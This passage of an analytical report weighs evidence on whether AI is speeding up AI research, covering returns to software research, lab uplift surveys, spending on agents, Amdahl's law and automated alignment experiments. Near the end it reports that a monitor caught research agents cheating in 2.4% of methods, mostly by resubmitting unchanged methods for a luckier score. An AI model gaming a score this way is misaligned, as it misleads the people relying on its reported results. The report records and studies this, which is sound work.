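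Still, simpler comparisons also point to several-fold gains a year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, measured by how well a model predicts text, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That works out at about 2.5 times a year. Ho gets 2 to 5 times a year by comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute and does far better on a test of general knowledge.

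These comparisons fit the lower estimates better than the higher ones, but they leave out much of what labs have recently gained from post-training. Threefold improvement a year is therefore a fair historical estimate for pretraining, but probably too low for everything labs do now. Tenfold is plausible but much less certain.

### What the estimates of r can tell us

The most direct estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The estimates cover computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ho and Whitfill measured output using existing estimates of efficiency growth in each subfield, and research effort by counting the papers published in it. Chan and colleagues describe the measure of effort slightly differently, as the number of unique authors who have published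 in the field.

The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.2, doubling efficiency takes about 78% more research effort, and at 1.9 it takes about 44% more. Language models have the highest central estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, all above one. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below one. At 0.38, doubling efficiency would take about six times the effort. So even if we accept the method, the estimates provide some support for a self-sustaining loop but don't establish one.

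Counting papers misses effort that spills over from elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision. But adding every computer vision paper would overstate the effort, since most have nothing to do with language. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the labs. If so, a broader measure of effort would show slower growth, and the estimate of r would be higher.

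The output data are also limited. Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each subfield, with no record of how efficiency changed from year to year. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that such records are rare in software research. Computer chess is an exception because researchers can track chess programs' ratings over time.

Data that give only an average rate constrain r much more than they constrain λ and β separately. On a steady path, a λ of 1.4 with a β of 1 fits the same two growth rates as a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5. Ho and Whitfill call their values of λ above one unrealistic and hope that the ratio is still sound. The 17-month timetable in Chan and colleagues' worked example depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on r, which is a further reason to distrust it.

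Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate for language models, using OpenAI's inputs instead of papers. From late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget, so research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency growing threefold a year, r is about 0.96.

That result is close to one, but it describes a lab whose compute was growing quickly. If the number of AI researchers increases while compute stays fixed, only the labour part of research effort grows. Ho and Whitfill's baseline assumption is that labour has one-third of the weight, so 10% more researchers increase effort by only about 3%. Acceleration after full automation then requires r > 3 instead of r > 1, and none of the central estimates is close to 3.

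A higher estimate of efficiency growth would instead raise r. The language-model figures assume that efficiency grows about threefold a year, and Ho now favours tenfold. He says this should raise r "several-fold", but the steady-path formula gives a factor of about 2.1 if effort growth is unchanged. An r of 0.96 would become about 2.0, which is above one but below three.

Chan and colleagues point out that the existing estimates of r also use training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on inference efficiency. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Part of that fall came from better hardware, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two kinds of efficiency.

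### Gains that depend on larger training runs

Estimates of r from historical data usually assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training models of different designs at a range of sizes. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, which transformers replaced.

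The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the scale of compute. The choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) and later refinements to the transformer seemed to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

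Extending these curves to about the largest training runs of 2024 and 2025 gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold over the LSTM. Ho reports that most of it comes from two changes, namely the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Once both were in place, their measured benefit kept growing as labs bought more compute, so a lab with fixed compute would not get the same benefit. Counting that growth as the result of continuing research can make historical estimates of r too high.

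Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals training compute $T$ multiplied by the smaller of $T$ and algorithmic quality $A$. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ again, from 100 to 1,000, does nothing until the lab has more compute. Automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but the lab couldn't use them until then.

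Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the usual assumption is wrong. Ho is more cautious about relying on one paper, and that caution is justified when it comes to the size of the effect. The study's largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which its curves extend. The study also leaves out post-training and takes its figure for data improvements from earlier work. It makes a good case that some important gains grow with scale, but it can't establish what share of recent frontier progress came from such gains.

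Labs may also have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI working with fixed compute might instead look for improvements that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers with little compute already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. If such a search works, the historical pattern is weak evidence of what a lab would discover once its compute stopped growing.

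There is also some evidence against an explosion driven by software. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Ho thinks that large gains without extra training compute are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, but he can't rule out that a large workforce of very capable AI researchers would find them. He considers a software-driven explosion less likely than he did before he looked into scale, although he doesn't think the bottlenecks are strong enough to exclude it.

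### Better algorithms or better data?

The usual definition of algorithmic efficiency also includes gains from better training data. Ho reports Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Labs used to train on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with AI, and aim it at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend billions of dollars on data and practice environments.

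This would help explain a puzzle in the estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that differences in their design could account for that.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, shows how much training compute the right data can save. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the original training compute, though that figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation lets a lab reproduce existing capabilities with little compute, but doesn't give it a way to go beyond its best model. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress, so Ho isn't fully convinced that data explain the gap.

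Models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he does think improved data explains this better than scale does. If he is right, the objection from scale is weaker for recent progress than for the long record behind the estimates of r.

Whether progress through data can sustain itself depends on where the data come from. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of pretraining text is probably a one-time gain. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Paying experts for more examples would keep progress dependent on human effort, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

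Post-training data may be easier for AI to supply. In mathematics and coding, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. Chan and colleagues note that AI research shares some of these advantages because AI agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own progress. In biology, a model may have to wait for slow or expensive laboratory results. Data could therefore limit AI's progress in many fields but slow its progress in AI research much less.

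Ho and Whitfill want experiments that separate the contributions of data and algorithms, since the historical record mixes them. They also propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much progress each group makes. These experiments could improve on the historical estimates, but testing whether the results hold at the frontier would require a frontier lab's compute.

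### The 15% threshold and how far it moves

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% more research effort per ECI point rests on the same uncertain quantities. In symbols, their condition is

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the response of research effort to AI capability and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the response of capability to efficiency. They set r at 1, because they take efficiency and research effort both to have tripled each year. For the last term, they use the historical relationship between ECI scores and training compute. Each e-fold increase in compute, meaning a factor of about 2.7, goes with 6.5 more ECI points. They assume that better efficiency raises capability just as much as the equivalent increase in compute would.

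With r at 1, each extra point must therefore raise research effort at a continuous rate of at least 1/6.5, or about 0.154. Cunningham and colleagues round this to 15%, although a full one-point step at this rate raises effort by about 17%.

The table shows how the threshold changes with r if everything else stays the same. Only the first row comes from Cunningham and colleagues. The other rows follow from their condition by simple arithmetic, with percentages on the same continuous scale.

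| Assumption | r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and research effort both triple each year | 1.0 | 15% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% |
| The growth rate of research effort doubles, to ninefold a year | 0.5 | 31% |
| Both changes together | 1.05 | 15% |

The 7% figure is uncertain because it combines a 2026 estimate of efficiency growth with effort growth from the years before coding agents spread through the labs. Ho thinks software progress may have sped up recently. If faster growth in research effort caused the speed-up, both growth rates need updating, and the threshold could return to around 15%. If efficiency was growing tenfold a year all along, 7% is the better figure.

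The choice could change whether today's loop counts as closed. Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain since early 2025 at about 9% per point, using a survey figure they consider too generous. That is below 15% but above 7%.

Scale-dependent progress also undermines the 6.5 points, and changing r doesn't fix that. If some improvements work only with larger training runs, a lab with fixed compute gets fewer points from the same measured gain in efficiency. If it got half as many, the threshold would double to about 31%, even with r at 1.

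The most useful new evidence would come from the labs. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. Measuring efficiency at several scales would show how much of the progress a lab could keep if its compute stopped growing.

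## How much AI adds to a lab's research output

The loop condition depends on how much more research a lab gets done when its AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this the hardest of their three terms to measure and say they have almost no evidence on it. Labs have published many figures on how their staff use AI, but most describe activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time. The condition depends instead on research uplift, the factor by which AI raises research output. A lab's uplift is normally smaller than its researchers' uplift, because research also takes compute for experiments, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster.

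### Lines of code

People most often quote the share of code that AI writes, but it is the least informative measure of uplift. Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines merged into its main codebase that it can attribute to Claude, its AI model. The true share is probably higher, because the attribution has gaps and some of the other lines come from automatic tools. But even a perfect count wouldn't measure productivity. An engineer who used to write a program in a day, and now spends a day instructing Claude and checking its work to get the same program, has gone from 0% to 100% AI-written code with no gain in output.

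The amount of code per engineer is a better measure because it at least counts output. At Anthropic it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Outside the labs, too, code has grown faster than programmers' productivity plausibly could have. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, roughly 14 times the 2025 rate.

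Some of the extra code is for work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have given an engineer four years to make these fixes, so they were useful but did not save four years of research time.

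The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research output than lines of code. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over that period, so the increase can't all be credited to AI agents. The report adds that researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. These changes save time for both the researchers who need help and the people who provide it, though OpenAI has no way to express the saving as a percentage.

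### Asking the researchers

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but expects the true increase was somewhat smaller, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

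Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 METR survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The two surveys are compatible, because METR asked a much wider range of people, most of whom would not have had access to Mythos Preview. But both rely on people's guesses about how their work would have gone without AI. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions, a problem that affects the March poll as well.

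Respondents may also have meant different things by "four times as much". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an AI safety research group, separates several meanings:

- **Serial labour acceleration** is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it.
- **Parallel labour acceleration** is how many times larger the company would have to be, with similar staff and no AI.
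- **Current work acceleration** is how many times longer this week's work would have taken without AI.

Current work acceleration can be much larger than the real gain in output. Suppose a researcher spends four days on core work, where AI is no help, and one day having an agent build a tool that would have taken 20 days by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 24 days instead of five, so the current work acceleration is nearly fivefold. But if the tool is worth only two days of core work, the researcher has done the equivalent of six days of core work in five, a real gain of 20%.

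Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration at Anthropic is about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. The guess is based on judgement rather than a new survey. Redwood Research also thinks that Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

### What the labs spend on agents

Spending figures are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI inference a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. For every eight-hour workday of human labour, the research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of agent time. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human working time. At Anthropic, around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time in August, according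 to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

Agent hours measure how long agents run, not how much research they produce, and the two are easy to confuse. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each human day, which OpenAI had not claimed. An agent can run for eight hours and fail, or take eight hours over something a person would finish in one. Over six months, people also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agent hours add up quickly when one person runs many agents at once. By June, according to separate OpenAI figures, the heaviest 1% of its in-house users regularly generated over 60 hours of agent work a day.

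The programmer Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's spending as climbing from near zero in February to about $150 a day in June, levelling off, then rising sharply to about $600 by late August. His best guess for the second rise is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise may come from the new model's price, since OpenAI values the usage at the prices customers pay.

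The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference also looks less dramatic given its low starting point. The share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less.

Spending can still help us estimate uplift if labs spend their money sensibly. Cunningham and colleagues argue as follows. A lab can get more AI labour by running more copies of its model or by switching to a better one. Older estimates of this trade-off imply that one extra ECI point is worth about 16% to 35% more copies. How much the extra AI labour adds to research effort again depends on its share of the research budget. In symbols,

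$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \gamma S_K$$

where $S_K$ is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and $\gamma$, which measures how much a better model is worth in extra copies, is between 0.15 and 0.3.

If a lab spends 10% of its research budget this way, each ECI point adds only 1.5% to 3% to its research effort. Reaching the 15% threshold from the previous section would take at least half the budget, or all of it with the lower value of $\gamma$. No lab has published its share. The formula could also understate the effect at a lab that still uses agents less than their value justifies. A 100-fold rise in six months suggests that OpenAI was in that position at the start of 2026.

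### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index also covers research work that produces no code. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude rated the level of automation.

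The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from zero (AI plays no part) to five (no person is involved). At level three AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level four it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The 26% reported for August is the share at level four, up from under 1% in February. Raj adds that over 90% of the work was at level three or above, and none was at level five.

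At least 64% of the work was therefore at level three. A modest gain in reliability could move many of those tasks to level four at once, so the headline share can jump without a similar increase in what AI contributes. The index also doesn't measure speed or value. If Claude leads a task that used to take a person a day, and the person then spends most of a day supervising and correcting it, the task still counts in full. A list of tasks from July may also be a poor match for the work done in February, since agents have changed what the staff work on.

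Another weakness is that Claude rates Claude, though an outsider could check the ratings by rating a sample of the same tasks. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators, whose work would include monitoring key metrics.

OpenAI has also published a breakdown of the text its agents produce by type of research work, using a list of tasks from Epoch AI. Every type grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest in January, and technical help and run monitoring have since grown notably. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the text. These figures show where researchers use agents, but they measure the amount of text rather than its value, so a short answer that saves a week of failed experiments counts for less than a long but unnecessary program.

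### Randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems by comparing similar tasks done with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. According to Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%.

That slowdown result is now out of date. The developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI tools. The gap between what developers believed and what happened still matters, because most recent uplift figures come from asking people.

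METR has not been able to repeat the trial with newer models because developers prefer to use AI. Kwa takes this preference as a sign that uplift is now large. It is some evidence, but the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping them.

The loop condition depends partly on the gain from slightly better AI, which a trial comparing AI with no AI would not measure. Cunningham and colleagues would like a trial that does measure it. A lab could, for instance, randomly give some researchers Claude Opus 4.7 and others Claude Opus 4.8, then compare how much they achieve. The two models are only one ECI point apart, so the trial would need many researchers or a long time to detect a difference of a few per cent.

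### From eight times the code to research output

Without such trials, Kwa has tried to work out researcher uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. He assumes that research takes both coding and other work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. In the simplest economic model (Cobb-Douglas), research output is

$$Y = q_n^{0.5}\, q_o^{0.5}$$

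where $q_n$ is the amount of code and $q_o$ the amount of other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

This model assumes that code can substitute for other work to a fixed degree. Kwa varies that degree and finds that the estimated uplift hardly changes, staying between 2.75 and about 3.1 times. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster for code output to rise eightfold. If code is a very good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a speed-up of about four times is enough. The estimate is stable partly by luck, because the differences in substitutability and coding speed-up happen to cancel out when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4.

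In another version, AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. This lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

It is less safe to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's trial, a comparison of ten developers suggested that they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa divides the eightfold rise by 1.83, the middle of that range, to get a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers uplift to about two. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun, or build things of little use. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who redo a project's entire statistical method for one check.

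The share of time spent coding matters even more. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding instead of 50%, the same eightfold rise gives an uplift of only 1.9. If they spent 70%, it gives 4.3. Combining the 30% share with the correction for longer code gives 1.56, almost exactly Redwood Research's guess.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, and he thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His estimate could also be too low, because he assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8. An uplift between 1.5 and 3 fits the published evidence better than 4 does, but the code figures can't narrow that range much further. Anthropic could narrow it by measuring how its researchers divide their time and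 how much longer the new code is for the same function.

### How much uplift would double the pace

The same uplift can imply very different effects on overall progress. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic puts the acceleration well short of a sustained doubling of the pace. A doubling "would require uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", according to the system card, as quoted by Redwood Research. If the observed uplift is the survey's fourfold figure, a doubling would require an uplift of about 40 times.

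Redwood Research thinks about five times would be enough. It assumes that the pace of AI research is proportional to

$$(\text{researcher uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{experimental compute})^{0.45}$$

With the same compute, an uplift of four makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research thinks only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research, and the rest comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). Doubling the pace of overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3. Redwood Research adds that the required uplift would be around eight under a separate model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

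The result depends mostly on the exponent on researcher uplift, which is the weight of labour in research. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Ho and Whitfill's baseline, from the previous section, is one-third. The figures below, except the 5.3, are calculated with Redwood Research's formula.

| Weight of labour in research | Researcher uplift needed to double overall progress |
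|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times |
| One-third | 16 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times |
| 0.25 | 39 times |

Anthropic's estimate would therefore make sense if labour had a weight of about a quarter, which is lower than Redwood Research allows. It would also make sense if Anthropic's real uplift was nearer 1.5 than 4, because ten times 1.5 is 15, close to the 16 that a weight of one-third implies. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell which of these it assumed, if either. Redwood Research also warns that its formula may fail for very large speed-ups.

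Kwa uses the same exponent of 0.55 but finds that research speed doubles at an uplift of about 3.5. His calculation leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. It suits a lab with a fixed supply of chips better, because such a lab has no larger training runs.

### Comparing uplift with the 15% threshold

To compare uplift with the loop condition, we have to divide it by the gain in AI capability that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding tool Claude Code. At that point, studies hadn't shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If researchers went from no uplift to fourfold uplift over those 16 points, their output grew by about 9% per point, the figure given in the previous section.

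Cunningham and colleagues also note that the gain to an individual researcher overstates the gain to the lab. The table corrects for this by giving labour a weight of one-third, and it adds the lower estimates of uplift. Only the 9% figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues. The percentages are on the same continuous scale as in the previous section.

| Researcher uplift over 16 ECI points | Gain per point for researchers | Gain per point for the lab, if labour has a weight of one-third |
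|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's survey) | 9% | 2.9% |
| 2.5 times (Kwa) | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| 2 times (top of METR's survey) | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research) | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Only the uncorrected fourfold figure comes near the 15% threshold or the 7% alternative, and correcting for labour puts it far below both. Even with Redwood Research's higher weight of 0.55, a fourfold uplift gives 4.8% per point.

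The survey was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, so the result of this calculation would change if the two models scored differently. The starting point could also be wrong. If AI was slowing Anthropic's researchers down in February 2025 as much as it slowed the developers in METR's trial, the gain for researchers would be about 10% per point instead of 9%. Neither correction is likely to close a gap this large.

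In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly thinks that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The labs' own reports can't settle the question. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown of how much recent progress came from AI's help with research and how much from compute, data and people.

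### Why the latest gain matters more than the average

The figures in the table are averages over about a year and a half, but the loop condition depends on what the next point of capability adds. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points raised researchers' output by only 20%, and the next eight raised it to four times the original level. The average would still be 9% per point, but the average over the last eight points would be 15%, which is at the threshold. If labour had a weight of one-third, that 15% would fall to 5%.

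Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was of little use to researchers.

Anthropic's code figures partly support this. According to Kwa, code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. His simple model converts these to uplifts of about 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. Most of the gain came in 2026, but uplift grew by about 52% in the first quarter and only 17% in the second. To calculate the gain per ECI point, we would need the scores of the models staff used each quarter, including unreleased ones.

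The gain per point could also start to fall, as Amdahl's law would suggest. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck.

A more recent estimate is much higher. Globaia's online guide to AI progress reports that METR published an independent assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026 and estimated that progress there had about doubled. By Redwood Research's formula, doubling progress would require a researcher uplift of about 5.3 if progress includes larger training runs, or about 3.5 if it means research alone. Both are well above Kwa's 2.5 for the spring. Either uplift rose quickly over the summer or the conversion formulas underweight AI's help. Globaia says METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

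## Which research work still needs people

Research uplift is an average over very different kinds of work. Agents write most of the code at a frontier lab, while people still decide what the lab should work on. The human work holds back the rest more when it makes up a larger share of the research, and less when the lab can reorganise its research to need less of it.

### Amdahl's law in a research lab

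Under Amdahl's law, if a share $f$ of the work runs $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes the tasks that fill 60 of those days ten times faster. Those tasks now take six days, while the tasks people do still take 40. The project finishes in 46 days, about 2.2 times as fast as before, and human tasks take up 87% of that time, up from 40%. If AI made the same 60 days of tasks a thousand times faster, the whole project would still be only about 2.5 times as fast as it was originally.

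From then on, a lab gains more by automating further tasks than by making the automated ones even faster. The fivefold limit at 80% automation rises to tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the pace, just as automating the first half of the work does. A lab could therefore automate most of its research and speed up only moderately, then speed up sharply when the last few tasks are automated.

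Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but a lab can change the mix. Some tasks exist only because people do the research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the example of writing a memo to summarise findings, which AI researchers might not need if they have other ways to share what they know. A lab can also replace judgement with trial and error. Suppose a researcher's chosen idea works one time in four and an agent's works one time in twenty. If agents can test five ideas with the resources it used to take to test one, the lab gets as many successes without the researcher's judgement.

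Anthropic argues that most progress already comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, since ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. It estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were 5% and agents did everything else instantly, then by Amdahl's law, research could go 20 times faster.

This reply works best when experiments need little compute and have clear results. If one test ties up a large share of a lab's chips, testing five poor ideas takes far more compute than choosing and testing one good one. Anthropic's staff also have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue, which suggests that good choices have become more valuable there as execution has become easier.

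### Writing code and running experiments

Epoch AI's task list divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The published experiments fit a slightly different division: choosing problems, designing experiments, writing code, running and debugging, interpreting results, and reviewing the work.

Writing code and running experiments need people least. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-ups depend on how much the starting code can be improved, so they are weak evidence about real training runs, but people and models can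 be compared because they worked on the same task.

Claude can also find faults in much larger systems. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days. Anthropic may have picked this incident because it went well. On the company's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although Claude also judged the results.

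Agents still need help with longer tasks. OpenAI found that the need for steering grew with complexity, and that people stepped in during over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That figure averages over six months in which the agents were improving, and it counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of rescue work. So it shows that a lab couldn't yet leave most such tasks unattended, but not how much human time the agents needed.

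### Designing experiments when success has a score

Agents also do well at designing experiments if someone has already decided how to score the results. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

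In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems, covering ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure, such as deception and flattery of the user. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, write the code, train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and check how the score changed. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

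For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. The experiment is good evidence that many attempts can beat one carefully considered attempt, but it doesn't show that agents have better ideas.

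A second comparison tests the value of human direction more directly. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so having an experienced researcher choose the starting point gave no measurable benefit. Human ideas were still an input, though, because all the agents had read a survey of earlier human research.

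The same method worked on a model more capable than the agent. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which raised that model's score on an audit of the ten behaviours to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is a small part of the loop, and people had still chosen the ten behaviours and limited the agent to creating data.

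Some supervision was necessary even here. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 methods the agents produced. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

### Research taste

Such experiments mostly leave to people the judgement that researchers call "taste", which includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. As the previous section noted, OpenAI's agents produce very little text on high-level planning, so there is less direct evidence on how well AI chooses a lab's overall direction than on how well it makes smaller choices.

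Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. For each one, it showed Claude the session up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It favored Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, over the researcher 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

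Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview would win about 42% of the time overall if the two kinds of moment were equally common and the 20% rate applied to it. Nobody has published how common each kind is in practice. The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful than either figure alone because the models were compared on the same decisions, and it suggests that taste is improving along with other skills.

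A model that usually chooses worse than a researcher could still help if the researcher can recognise when one of its suggestions is better than their own. This would raise the researcher's output, but the work would still need the researcher to judge the suggestions.

### Two papers that failed

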